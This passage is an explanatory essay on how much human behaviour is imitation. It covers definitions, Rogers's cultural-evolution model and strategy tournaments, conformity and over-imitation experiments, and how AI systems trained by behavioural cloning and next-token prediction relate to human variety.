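# How much of human action is imitation, and whether AI trained to imitate people can match its variety

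## What counts as imitation, in people and in machines

Imitation is behaviour that copies someone else's. Children pick up gestures from their parents, newcomers to an office pick up its jokes, and much of modern artificial intelligence (AI) consists of programs that learn to reproduce what people have written or done. How much of their behaviour do people copy from one another? Can an AI system that learns by copying people reproduce the whole range of what they do, or only the most common parts?

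Neither question can be answered until "imitation" has a fixed meaning, which it lacked for a long time. At the turn of the twentieth century, the sociologist Gabriel Tarde and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin used the word for any influence of one mind on another, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on imitation. In that sense almost everything people do is imitation, because almost nobody acts free of influence, so there is little left to measure. Most researchers now use a much narrower sense.

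### The narrow sense and its neighbours

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Imitation* (2021), defines imitation by two conditions. The parts of the copier's body must move, relative to one another, as the demonstrator's did, and seeing the demonstrator must have caused the match.

Her example is a pair of baboons sitting side by side. One picks up a stick with a power grip, laying the flat of her hand on it and curling all four fingers round it towards the palm. The other appears to watch and, a few minutes later, picks up a stick too. It doesn't matter whether he took the same stick. If he lifted it with his fingertips and thumb, he very probably did not imitate her, since his fingers moved differently from hers. If he used the power grip, he may have imitated her, but he may also have used it by chance or because it was the only practical way to hold the sticks lying about, in which case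 his grip matched hers but was not caused by it.

A single episode cannot separate these possibilities, so experimenters run a two-action test. Some observers see the power grip, others see the fingertip grip, and the experimenters check whether each group then favours the grip it saw. In a weaker check, the ghost control, observers see a stick rise into the air with no hand on it. If they use the power grip after watching an animal but not after watching the floating stick, they may be imitating, or the animal's presence may have made the stick more interesting and they chose that grip by coincidence.

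*The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) adopts the definition as a purely behavioural description, with no assumptions about intention or learning. A woman who crosses her legs because her friend just did is therefore imitating, even if she never notices. The definition describes body movements, but much of what people copy is wording, purchases and choices. Extended to these, imitation means doing something because one saw another do it, and doing it in the same way.

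Emulation is copying the result of an action without copying the method. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a diner who sees someone move a potato across a plate with a fork. She can push things around until her own plate looks the same, without holding the fork the way they did. Emulation and imitation are both kinds of social learning, which is any learning that other people influence, including through instruction and reading. Individual learning is finding out for oneself, by trial and error or by reasoning. Social learning is easily mistaken for imitation. Reports from the 1950s onwards described Japanese macaques as imitating one another in washing potatoes, but they equated imitation with social learning. Heyes writes that few if any biologists now believe the monkeys learned by copying one another's movements.

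People can also act alike without copying. Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947 in English), describes people on a crowded street who put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are reacting to a common cause, the rain, and not to each other. Weber also says the press can influence large numbers of scattered readers at once. That case is harder for a researcher, who may see only the readers and mistake their similar behavior for contagion.

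Habit is repeating one's own earlier behaviour when a familiar cue appears. Weber thought that most everyday action came close to an "almost automatic reaction to habitual stimuli", though he gave no count. A habit may have begun as a copy, which makes it hard to say how many acts of imitation it involves. If a woman learned as a girl to make coffee the way her mother did, and has made it that way every morning for twenty years, we could count only the first time as imitation or count all of the roughly seven thousand mornings.

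### The share of copying depends on the unit

Any measure of how much of an action is copied depends on how finely the action is described. Suppose a man cooks the lentil soup his grandmother used to make. His goal is entirely copied, since he makes this soup because she did. Most of his recipe is copied too. He fries the onions first and adds the lemon last, as she did, but he uses coriander instead of her cumin and has bought a pressure cooker, so perhaps eight steps in ten are hers. Fewer of his hand movements may be copied. He may hold the knife as she did, having stood beside her, but his way of stirring comes from years with his own pans. If we count only exact sequences of movements, he copied nothing, because nobody has ever chopped, tasted and glanced at the clock in exactly the order he did that evening.

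There is some reason to expect people to copy few hand movements in work like this. Heyes argues that success in making stone axes depends on where and how hard the hammer meets the stone, and that a novice soon learns from experience which grip helps. Gestures are different, since an "ok" sign means nothing unless thumb and forefinger meet. Soup is more like the axes, because its success depends on what happens in the pot. A cook could emulate it perfectly while imitating hardly any of the movements.

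Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022), in *Grains of Description in Biological and Cultural Transmission*, call this the grain problem. A grain is a choice of which features to look at and how finely to describe them. They imagine children playing the telephone game in Mandarin, where the message "mǎ" (horse) turns into "mā" (mother). A listener who ignores tone hears a faithful copy, while a Mandarin speaker hears a different word. In another example, a figure changes shade and shape each time someone copies it, but every copy is still red and four-sided. Someone who can choose any grain can describe nearly any case of cultural transmission as either replication or poor copying.

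Geneticists avoid this problem because the order of the bases in DNA affects the organism, while the carbon isotopes in the same molecule, so far as anyone knows, do not. A copy of a gene therefore counts as faithful whatever its isotopes. Bourrat and Charbonneau find no such privileged level of description for culture, and their earlier paper, *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution* (2021), concludes that there seems to be no fact of the matter about fidelity independent of the researcher's framework. Still, once a study specifies its unit, how often people copy at that unit is an ordinary empirical question. The 2022 paper recommends using the finer description, down to the limit of what a learner can perceive, because researchers can always drop detail later but can't recover what they didn't record.

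The choice of unit also affects the evidence for causation. With a coarse unit, nearly every action matches some other, so a match is weak evidence that one person copied another. Millions of people may have soup on the same evening, many of them because it is cold. Matches are rare when the unit is fine, but a detailed one is hard to attribute to chance. High estimates of imitation are most doubtful when the unit is coarse and nobody has ruled out a shared cause, such as the weather.

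### How machines imitate

In machine learning, imitation learning means training a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce. The simplest form is behavioural cloning. Developers record a demonstrator at work and split the record into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. For a self-driving car, a pair might be a camera image and a turn of the wheel. The developers then adjust the system's internal numbers to make it as likely as possible to take the recorded actions in the recorded situations. The demonstrator need not be human. *LM-GRASP* (2026), which applies the technique to putting jobs in order, uses a search algorithm as the demonstrator.

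Language models learn in the same way. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. To write, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. The token is a fixed unit of imitation in training, and human culture has no such unit, but anyone who tests the finished model must still choose whether to compare wording, meaning or results.

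Training lowers a model's loss. For one example, the loss is −log π(y | x), where x is the situation, y is the action the demonstrator took, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that action. Developers average this over all the examples, which favours a model with the right frequencies. Suppose that, when someone asks how they are, 60% of people answer "fine", 30% "not bad" and 10% "terrible". A model that gives the three answers exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.90, using natural logarithms. One that puts 98% on "fine" and 1% on each of the others has a loss of about 1.85. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the loss differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution departs from that of the data. A model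 therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the whole distribution, including the rare answers.

That spread is diversity, the range of actions people take in the same situation. It can come from one person varying over time or from differences between people, and a model can get one of these right and the other wrong. A program that answers "fine" six times in ten, as people do, matches the population's spread but is a poor imitation of a particular man who always answers "terrible".

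A base model continues text, which is not the same as following instructions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. This is still behavioural cloning, but with more selective demonstrations. Another, preference training, uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has no answer to copy. It produces its own answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

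RL is closer to imitation than it sounds. Song and colleagues show that some forms of RL can be written as fitting the model to its own successes. If a model makes sixteen attempts at a puzzle and gets four right, the update in their system ignores the twelve failures and treats the four successes as demonstrations, each with a weight of four (one divided by the success rate). If all sixteen fail, there is no update. Reward in this form therefore selects from a repertoire that imitation supplied. It also doesn't protect rare answers as the imitation loss does. Average reward, the simplest RL objective, is just as high for a model that always gives the same correct answer as for one that gives fifty different correct answers.

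"Imitation" means different things for people and machines. Heyes's definition concerns how someone performs an act, while a cloned system matches whatever its developers recorded. A language model that reproduces a chess commentator's remarks copies the form of the text. The data never included the thinking behind the remarks, so the model may imitate the commentator's sentences but only emulate the thinking, reaching the same remarks by a different route.

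### Imitation as a way to train AI

In February 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine-learning systems, though only a small minority of researchers worked on it explicitly. Object recognition systems copied the people who label pictures, translation systems copied human translators, and voice transcription systems copied human transcribers. He named reinforcement learning (RL) as the clearest exception. Game-playing AI was another, because it optimises an objective that doesn't come from records of human play, although he noted that a recent Go result came from copying experts. He saw real interest in imitation even within RL, because outside simple domains it is hard to define a reward that produces the desired behaviour.

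Christiano thought that if these techniques ran into difficulty at larger scale, it would be because they "may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". In all three of his fields, they seem to have been augmented. Systems still learn from examples, but many of the examples now come from other machines. In translation, the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on translations by humans and by Google's Gemini, followed by RL against automatic measures of quality. *Index-Translate* (2026) describes a similar process, using training translations regenerated by frontier models. For speech, the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports about 40 million hours of "pseudo-labelled" audio, meaning audio with machine-made transcripts, and the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) adds RL after the supervised stage. The developers of *SAM 3* (2025), an object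 recognition system, gave part of the labelling to AI annotators and more than doubled the labelling rate. A system that learns from machine-made examples copies people indirectly, and those examples cannot restore any variety that the intermediate model has lost.

Olmo 3 has an unusually full public record for a language model, which Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) set out in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. In the final training runs for its larger reasoning model, the stages that fit existing text, from pretraining through a first round of fine-tuning, took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Preference training and RL together took about 97,000, or 8% of the total. Measured by compute, Olmo 3 is therefore mostly a product of imitation, though its final stage, RL, does not imitate people. Yet compared with preference training alone, RL added 8 to 13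 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, across both sizes of model. The best split may also shift as compute budgets grow. In experiments with far smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the ideal share of compute for RL is about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million.

### Why the two questions come apart

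Even if people mostly copy, it doesn't follow that a machine trained to copy them could do most of what they do. Behavioural cloning starts from a record of acts, and nothing in the record marks which of them the demonstrator copied from someone else. A proverb and the first statement of a new theorem are both strings of tokens, and the loss applies to them in the same way. A machine could therefore reproduce a wholly original act that is in its data and fail at a wholly derivative one that is not, such as telling a family's old joke that nobody ever wrote down. Nor does predicting an act correctly show that the person copied it from anyone. A model may correctly predict what a man will cook on Friday because he cooks the same dish every Friday.

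How much people imitate could still matter for machines, because copying makes behavior more regular. If diners tend to order what the person before them ordered, knowing the first order makes the second easier to guess, and a model can learn this pattern from enough examples. Other things being equal, a population that copies more should be easier to predict. But predictability alone doesn't measure copying, because habit and shared conditions such as bad weather also make people predictable.

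New acts may matter more than their share of human action suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 acts in 100 repeat what others have done and five are new. A model that got only the 95 right would do well on most averages but would miss any new recipe or proof. Many new acts will be slips, or experiments that deserved to fail. But if the acts people most want from a machine are among the new ones, a loss that weights every recorded act equally is a poor guide to whether the machine can produce those acts.

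## How much copying theories of cultural evolution predict

Trying something new usually takes more effort or carries more risk than copying. Someone who finds unfamiliar mushrooms in a wood can taste them and risk poisoning, or can pick only the kinds that a healthy neighbour eats. Somebody once had to find out which kinds were safe, perhaps by falling ill, and the copier benefits without taking that risk. But a village where everyone copied would be slow to notice if a poisonous lookalike spread into the wood. Copying works only if somebody has found out what works and conditions haven't changed much since.

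Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way ideas and techniques spread and change over generations, have modelled this trade-off mathematically. Most of their models don't separate imitation from emulation. A copier ends up with the behaviour of whoever it watched, so "copying" here covers every kind of social learning.

### Rogers's model

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) presents the best-known model, in which an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, lives in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps work out for themselves which behaviour suits current conditions, though the effort reduces their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Offspring inherit their parents' way of learning, so the way that produces more offspring becomes more common.

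*Model 18*, a tutorial in computer modelling, works through a version with convenient numbers. Every animal starts with a payoff of 1 and gains another 1 if its behaviour suits current conditions. Individual learning finds a suitable behaviour half the time and subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, so an individual learner averages 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, whatever the others do. Copying subtracts nothing. From one generation to the next, conditions stay the same with probability 0.9. When they change, none of the previous generation's behaviour suits the new conditions.

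The first copier does well, earning 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, because half the animals it might copy are right and their behaviour still works nine times in ten. Copiers therefore multiply. As they become more common, a copier is more likely to copy another copier, that copied another in turn, so the information it gets is older.

A share q of the animals copy, and a share Q behave correctly. Half the individual learners behave correctly, and a copier does so if the animal it copied did and conditions have not changed since. In the long run, Q = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.9qQ, which gives Q = 0.5(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q). A copier earns 1 + 0.9Q.

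| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| all | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Copiers stop spreading at 83% of the population, where copying and individual learning do equally well. The average is then 1.30, the same as before copying evolved, a result known as Rogers's paradox. A population with fewer copiers would be better off, but copiers would spread in it because they would do better than individual learners and leave more offspring. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes these copiers as free riders and compares them to a student who cheats on a test.

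In Rogers's model, 90% of animals could copy and behaviour could still match conditions closely (a correlation of 0.9) only if the environment changed just once in 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. Rogers expected more copying in some activities than in others. He expected more for hunting techniques, because they are hard to discover and go out of date slowly, and less for choosing which food to look for, because the best choice may change too quickly for tradition to help much.

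*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* extends the model to networks where people learn from AI systems that are also learning from people.

### Ways out of the paradox

Like most people, Rogers did not think human culture had been useless. The paper concludes that if culture benefits people, it must do so through something the model leaves out. It lists four candidates, including that learners may choose when to copy and that they may improve what they have copied.

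Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a "critical learner" who copies first and turns to individual learning only if the copied behaviour fails. With the tutorial's numbers, 91% of a population of critical learners end up behaving correctly, with an average payoff of about 1.87. About 82% keep what they copied, close to the 83% who copy in Rogers's version. Populations with nearly equal amounts of copying can therefore have very different payoffs, depending on whether the copiers check that the behaviour works. Enquist and colleagues found that other strategies could not displace critical learners unless copying was very inaccurate, the environment was very changeable, or copying reduced payoffs much more than individual learning did.

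But a critical learner must be able to tell whether a copied behaviour works, and in the tutorial this check takes no time or effort. A hunter can see at once whether an arrow flies straight, but it is much harder to judge whether a way of preparing food prevents illness years later.

Boyd and colleagues describe another kind of selective learner, who relies on direct evidence when it is clear and copies when it isn't. For example, a hunter who happens to see a wounded bear's tracks can learn what they look like, and the others can copy the hunter. In their models, this strategy raises the population's average payoff. If clear evidence is rare, most individuals copy most of the time, even when their own weak evidence favours something else.

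The paradox disappears when people can improve what they copy, because they no longer start from nothing. Designing a good bow from scratch is hard, but a small random change to a decent bow has about an even chance of helping. If an animal cannot copy, its improvements are lost when it dies. People can start with the bow their grandparents finished with, so the effort put into each improvement benefits everyone who comes later.

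Copying without such checks can even lower the average payoff. In the simulations in *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved*, where the population was spread out in space, pure copying could become more common while pushing the average payoff below that of individual learners.

### Two tournaments

Modellers can analyse only a few strategies by hand. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) tested far more by offering €10,000 for the best one. Entrants wrote rules for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had small payoffs and a few had large ones, and each payoff had some chance of changing every round. An agent made one move per round. With Innovate, it learned a random new behaviour and its exact payoff. With Observe, it saw, with some error, what another agent was doing. With Exploit, it used a behaviour it already knew. Only Exploit earned anything,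 so an agent earned nothing in the rounds it spent learning. Agents lived for about 50 rounds on average, and those that earned more left more offspring with the same rules.

The 104 entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together. The winner, discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. The organisers had not expected copying to do so well, since Innovate took no longer than Observe and introduced no errors. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

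Copying won because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew. An agent that observed others therefore usually saw one of their better behaviours, while an agent that innovated got a random behaviour it had not yet tried, and most of those were poor. Copying did badly when the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from this selection. When they rewrote discountmachine to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

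Still, among the ten finalists, the strategies that ranked higher tended to earn less when everybody used them. A population of pure copiers could keep its payoffs high only if copying errors sometimes introduced a behaviour that nobody had meant to try.

Such luck also occurs outside simulations. Boyd and colleagues describe Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland who in 1824 was trying to steady his kayak enough to shoot from it. He fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work.

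*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a second tournament with a fourth move, Refine, which made a one-step improvement to a behaviour the agent already knew. Each step added less than the one before, but about ten were enough to lift a behaviour above the best unrefined one. An agent that copied a refined behaviour received all the improvements at once. There were 51 entries, and Cownden and Lillicrap won again, with a strategy called farsightpolymorph.

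Refining raised the whole population's income, but it usually didn't benefit the agent who did it, because others soon copied the result without giving up any income to produce it. The top four entries all refined, but only under restricted conditions. In 60% of the simulations that allowed refining, the population reached the highest possible level of refinement. In those simulations, the best strategy was often to observe once and repeat that behaviour for life, because almost anything a newcomer saw was already better than what it could find alone. In populations with few improvements to copy, these blind copiers lost to agents that refined selectively. Farsightpolymorph did well partly because it stopped refining once it estimated that its world was already highly refined.

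As refinement rose, agents settled on a handful of behaviours and knowledge of the rest died out. Miu and colleagues compare this to findings from online programming contests. They suggest that real societies stay more varied because conditions differ from place to place and people combine old techniques into new ones, which the agents could not do.

The tournament's rules favoured blind copying. Refining never made a behaviour worse, and an agent could copy a behaviour with a hundred improvements as easily as one with none. If complicated techniques are harder to copy in real life, blind copying should work less well there. Researchers disagree about how well people copy such techniques, and about how far culture depends on copying them well.

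### What carries culture

Boyd and colleagues argue that people live by methods they learned from others and do not fully understand. One of their cases is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became stuck in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The whole crew died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen wintered there in 1903–04, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The contrast is good evidence that intelligent adults cannot quickly work out a whole way of life by themselves. It is much weaker evidence that people do not fully understand the methods they use, since the Netsilik may have known why their clothes were warm.

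In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not work out how to make them until migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish that can carry toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different explanations for them, so the rule must be able to spread without the reasoning behind it.

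The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin doubt that faithful copying keeps traditions stable. Sperber imagines a chain of people who each draw what the last person drew. A meaningless scribble changes at every step, but a five-pointed star survives because each person recognises it and draws a star, correcting the previous person's wobbles. The drawings stay alike partly because people reconstruct the star from knowledge they already share. Morin, in *How Traditions Live and Die*, adds that appealing traditions get many chances to spread, so they can last even if most transmissions are inaccurate.

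Reconstruction works less well for arbitrary details. A learner can't work out the correct finger positions for an unfamiliar gesture from general knowledge, so they have to copy them. The Fijian taboos look arbitrary to the women who follow them, which also counts against reconstruction. But a taboo may be easy to pass on because it consists of familiar fish names, which a listener can recognise and repeat, much as people recognise and redraw Sperber's star.

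Scott-Phillips (2022) criticises the further claim that natural selection gave humans special capacities for imitation. People may tend to copy prestigious individuals without having evolved to do so. Scott-Phillips gives more weight to human communication, which is flexible enough to carry almost any information. The dispute is about where the ability to imitate came from, and either answer is compatible with a great deal of copying.

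The psychologist Claudio Tennie thinks many apparent traditions consist of behaviour that individuals can reinvent. There is little disagreement about this for other animals. Boyd and Richerson (1996) write that, with few exceptions, animal social learning spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned on their own, such as a rat's taste for a food it has smelled on another rat. Tennie extends the idea to early stone tools. In 2022 he and his colleagues gave stones and a puzzle that required a cutting edge to 25 people who did not know early techniques for flaking stone. The participants worked out such techniques without a demonstration. But they were modern adults who had used knives all their lives, so the result may overstate what early humans could do alone.

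Other experiments suggest that stone-working is harder to pass on. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that in some of them even imitation failed to preserve early techniques, and that learners may need gestures or language from a teacher. It also reports that, for other tasks, emulation was enough for a technique to improve over generations in some experiments but not in others.

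Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, emphasise technical reasoning, the ability to work out how tools and materials behave. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* recounts the main evidence against its importance, an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019). Students slid weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheels. Across fourteen chains of five students, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour to 146, close to the maximum of about 154, but scores on a ten-question test of how the wheel worked barely changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5.

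The wheels got better without the students understanding them better. The students still favoured weight positions that gave the wheel a faster start, so some intuition was guiding the search. Osiurak's group later repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding rose along with speed. Weinstein and Baldwin (2020), in *Causal learning in CTC*, question Osiurak and Reynaud's reading of the evidence but agree that causal understanding is central. Together, the two wheel experiments suggest that a technique can improve while people understand it poorly, but neither shows that it could improve if they had no understanding at all.

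If Sperber and Morin are right, one person may learn from another to do the same thing but reconstruct most of the details themselves. The amount of social learning would be the same, but less of it would be imitation.

### Why the models do not give a percentage

Rogers's 83% changes a lot with modest changes to the model's assumptions. If the penalty for individual learning is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the share of copiers at equilibrium falls to 56%. The share is zero at a penalty of 0.05 and 100% at 0.5. If conditions change in one generation out of five instead of one in ten, the share falls from 83% to about 63%. These quantities must differ enormously between choosing a sandwich and learning to build a kayak, and nobody has measured them for human life as a whole.

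The tournaments have a different problem. Discountmachine's agents copied almost every time they learned, but successful agents spent little of their lives learning and mostly repeated what they already knew. If an agent observes a behaviour once and then uses it for thirty rounds, we could count that as one copy or thirty, as with the woman who makes coffee her mother's way.

Some models also predict far more sameness than real groups show. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which people are rewarded only for correctly forecasting a yes-or-no event. Those who look for information are right 52% of the time. Followers ask eleven others and go with the majority, so a lone follower among informed people is right about 55% of the time. Following therefore spreads until followers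 are mostly polling one another and have lost their advantage. By then nearly everyone is a follower and holds the same belief. De Courson and colleagues get lasting disagreement by adding two motives, a wish for an audience and a taste for original opinions.

These models are more useful for comparing situations. They predict more copying where mistakes do more harm, where conditions change slowly and where other people have already picked out what works. Experimenters can vary each of these factors and see whether the amount of copying changes. But in experiments people tend to rely on information from others less than they should to be most accurate, so a model can be right about when copying is beneficial and still overestimate how much people copy.

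## Experiments on how readily people copy

Experiments on copying seem to contradict one another. In some, people copy steps they can see are useless or repeat an answer they can see is wrong. In others, people mostly keep their own answer even when they could earn more by using someone else's. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what counted as copying and in how much copying would have been right.

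### Steps that do nothing

In 2005 the psychologists Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that had no effect. When the box was opaque, both species often copied everything. When it was transparent, so that they could see which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped those steps but the children kept doing them. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* puts its start at about 14 months of age. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times.

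Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot such steps in demonstrations with household objects. In one, an adult stroked the side of a jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult use unfamiliar objects. They often copied the useless steps, even under time pressure and after the adult had told them to copy only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues conclude that a child who sees an adult do something to an object on purpose comes to believe that the action is part of how the object works.

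People seem to over-imitate more as they get older, so mistaken beliefs about objects are probably not the whole explanation. If they were, people would over-imitate less as they learned how things work. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, children and adults watched someone open a puzzle box with several layers, then tried it themselves three times. They performed 46% of the unnecessary actions on the first attempt, 40% on the second and 38% on the third. The age groups did not differ overall, but on the first layer adults performed 58% of the unnecessary actions and children 43%.

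Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe two other explanations. People may think the extra steps are part of the proper way to do the task, which everyone ought to follow. Or they may copy everything at first, in case it matters, and drop steps later. The falling rate on the puzzle box fits the second explanation, although on the third attempt people still performed most of the useless steps they had copied at first. Beliefs about which actions cause the result probably matter too. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied less when the adult used different tools for the useless and useful actions, which may have made it easier to judge each action separately.

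Participants might also copy to please the experimenter. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed that motive by disguising a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box using both useful and useless steps. Most children and most adults who watched then copied every useless step, although nobody was teaching them and they did not know they were in an experiment.

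### A wrong answer in public

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked small groups to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. All but one of the people in each group were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn. His 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials. A later meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications, most of them with male students in the United States.

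Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with 202 students in the final analysis. Each sat with five confederates and answered fifth. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the ten trials, and the students answered those six wrongly 33% of the time. When the confederates answered correctly, almost no student made a mistake, so the group caused the errors, not poor eyesight. In a second set of groups, students earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate was 25%.

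Paying people to be accurate can also increase conformity. In an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, 90 participants tried to identify people they had briefly seen. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. People go along with an obvious mistake to avoid the embarrassment of standing out, and a reward gives them a reason to put up with that embarrassment. When the answer is unclear, other people's opinions are evidence, and someone who badly wants to be right has more reason to use them. The sample was small for a design with four conditions, so this pattern needs more support.

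Franzen and Mader also asked their students five political questions after the confederates had answered. For example, 72% said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the group had said yes, compared with 29% when it had said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. If some students say whatever the group says and the rest give their own opinion, the gap equals the share who go along, so the 38% is comparable to the 33% for lines. Both figures describe what students said in front of five other people, which may not be what they believed.

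### Fingers that follow other fingers

People also copy movements without intending to. *Validation of an online imitation-inhibition task* describes the usual test. A participant lifts the index finger on seeing the number 1 and the middle finger on seeing the number 2. At the same moment, a hand on the screen lifts either the same finger or the other one. In *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, 196 people took 426 milliseconds to respond when the fingers matched and 473 when they did not.

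Some of that difference may have little to do with imitation, because people respond faster to anything that happens on the same side as their own movement. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2026), in *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation*, separated the two effects in an online experiment with 4,447 people in 22 countries. People responded about 44 milliseconds faster when they saw movement on the same side as their own, but only about 6 to 10 milliseconds faster when they saw the same finger move.

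Reaction times show that people have a tendency to copy, but error rates are more useful for judging how often they act on it. In the first of six experiments in *Group membership does not modulate automatic imitation*, participants lifted the wrong finger on about 2% of trials when the hand on the screen matched their instructions and on 6% to 7% when it didn't. The task used only two fingers, so a mistake on a mismatched trial meant lifting the finger they had just seen move. Participants therefore resisted the urge to copy on the great majority of mismatched trials. The test also doesn't identify people who unconsciously copy others' gestures in ordinary company. *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, published in 2017, reports that the two tendencies are unrelated.

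### Staying with one's own answer

Researchers often use estimation tasks to measure how much weight people give to others' judgments. A participant sees a picture of many animals for six seconds and guesses how many there were. The participant then sees another person's guess and can revise their own. Someone who guesses 60, sees a guess of 80 and changes to 67 has moved 7/20 of the way toward the other guess, so their score, called social information use, is 0.35.

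*Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) found an average of 0.37 among 203 Americans who estimated numbers of animals, and 0.30 among 213 who predicted state results in the 2020 presidential election. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (Hofmans and van den Bos, 2025) also found an average of 0.37, among 132 Dutch adolescents and adults who estimated the share of blue mushrooms in a forest from a sample. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (Hofmans and van den Bos, 2025) reports 0.34 for an online version of the mushroom task and 0.39 for one in a brain scanner, though the 68 adults in the scanner seem to be the same people as the adults in the developmental study. All three mushroom averages are probably a little high, because the researchers excluded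 anyone who ignored the other person's estimate on more than 70% of trials. Counting the 15 people excluded from the online version for this reason as zeros would lower its average from 0.34 to about 0.30.

If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each does best by moving halfway toward the other's guess. Moving a fraction *s* of the way multiplies the average squared error of a single guess by (1 − *s*)² + *s*². This factor is 1 for someone who never moves, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway and 0.53 for someone who always moves 0.37 of the way, the average shift. So if everyone moved by the average amount, under-using others' guesses would barely reduce accuracy.

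But in the animal task, people kept their first guess in 19% of rounds, adopted the other guess outright in 9% and compromised in 72%. Those proportions give an error of about 0.66, so participants got at most about two-thirds of the available improvement. Outright copying contributed nothing to that improvement, because replacing one guess with another equally good one doesn't change the average error.

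Estimation tasks last seconds and involve no skill, but Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, used a task closer to learning a craft. Students designed a virtual arrowhead by choosing its height, width, thickness, shape and colour, then used it on a hunt, where they could score up to 1,000 calories. A season had 30 hunts, and students weren't told the best design. From the second hunt on, they could either adjust their own arrowhead or replace it with one used by any of five earlier players, whose total scores they could see. Higher scores earned them more money.

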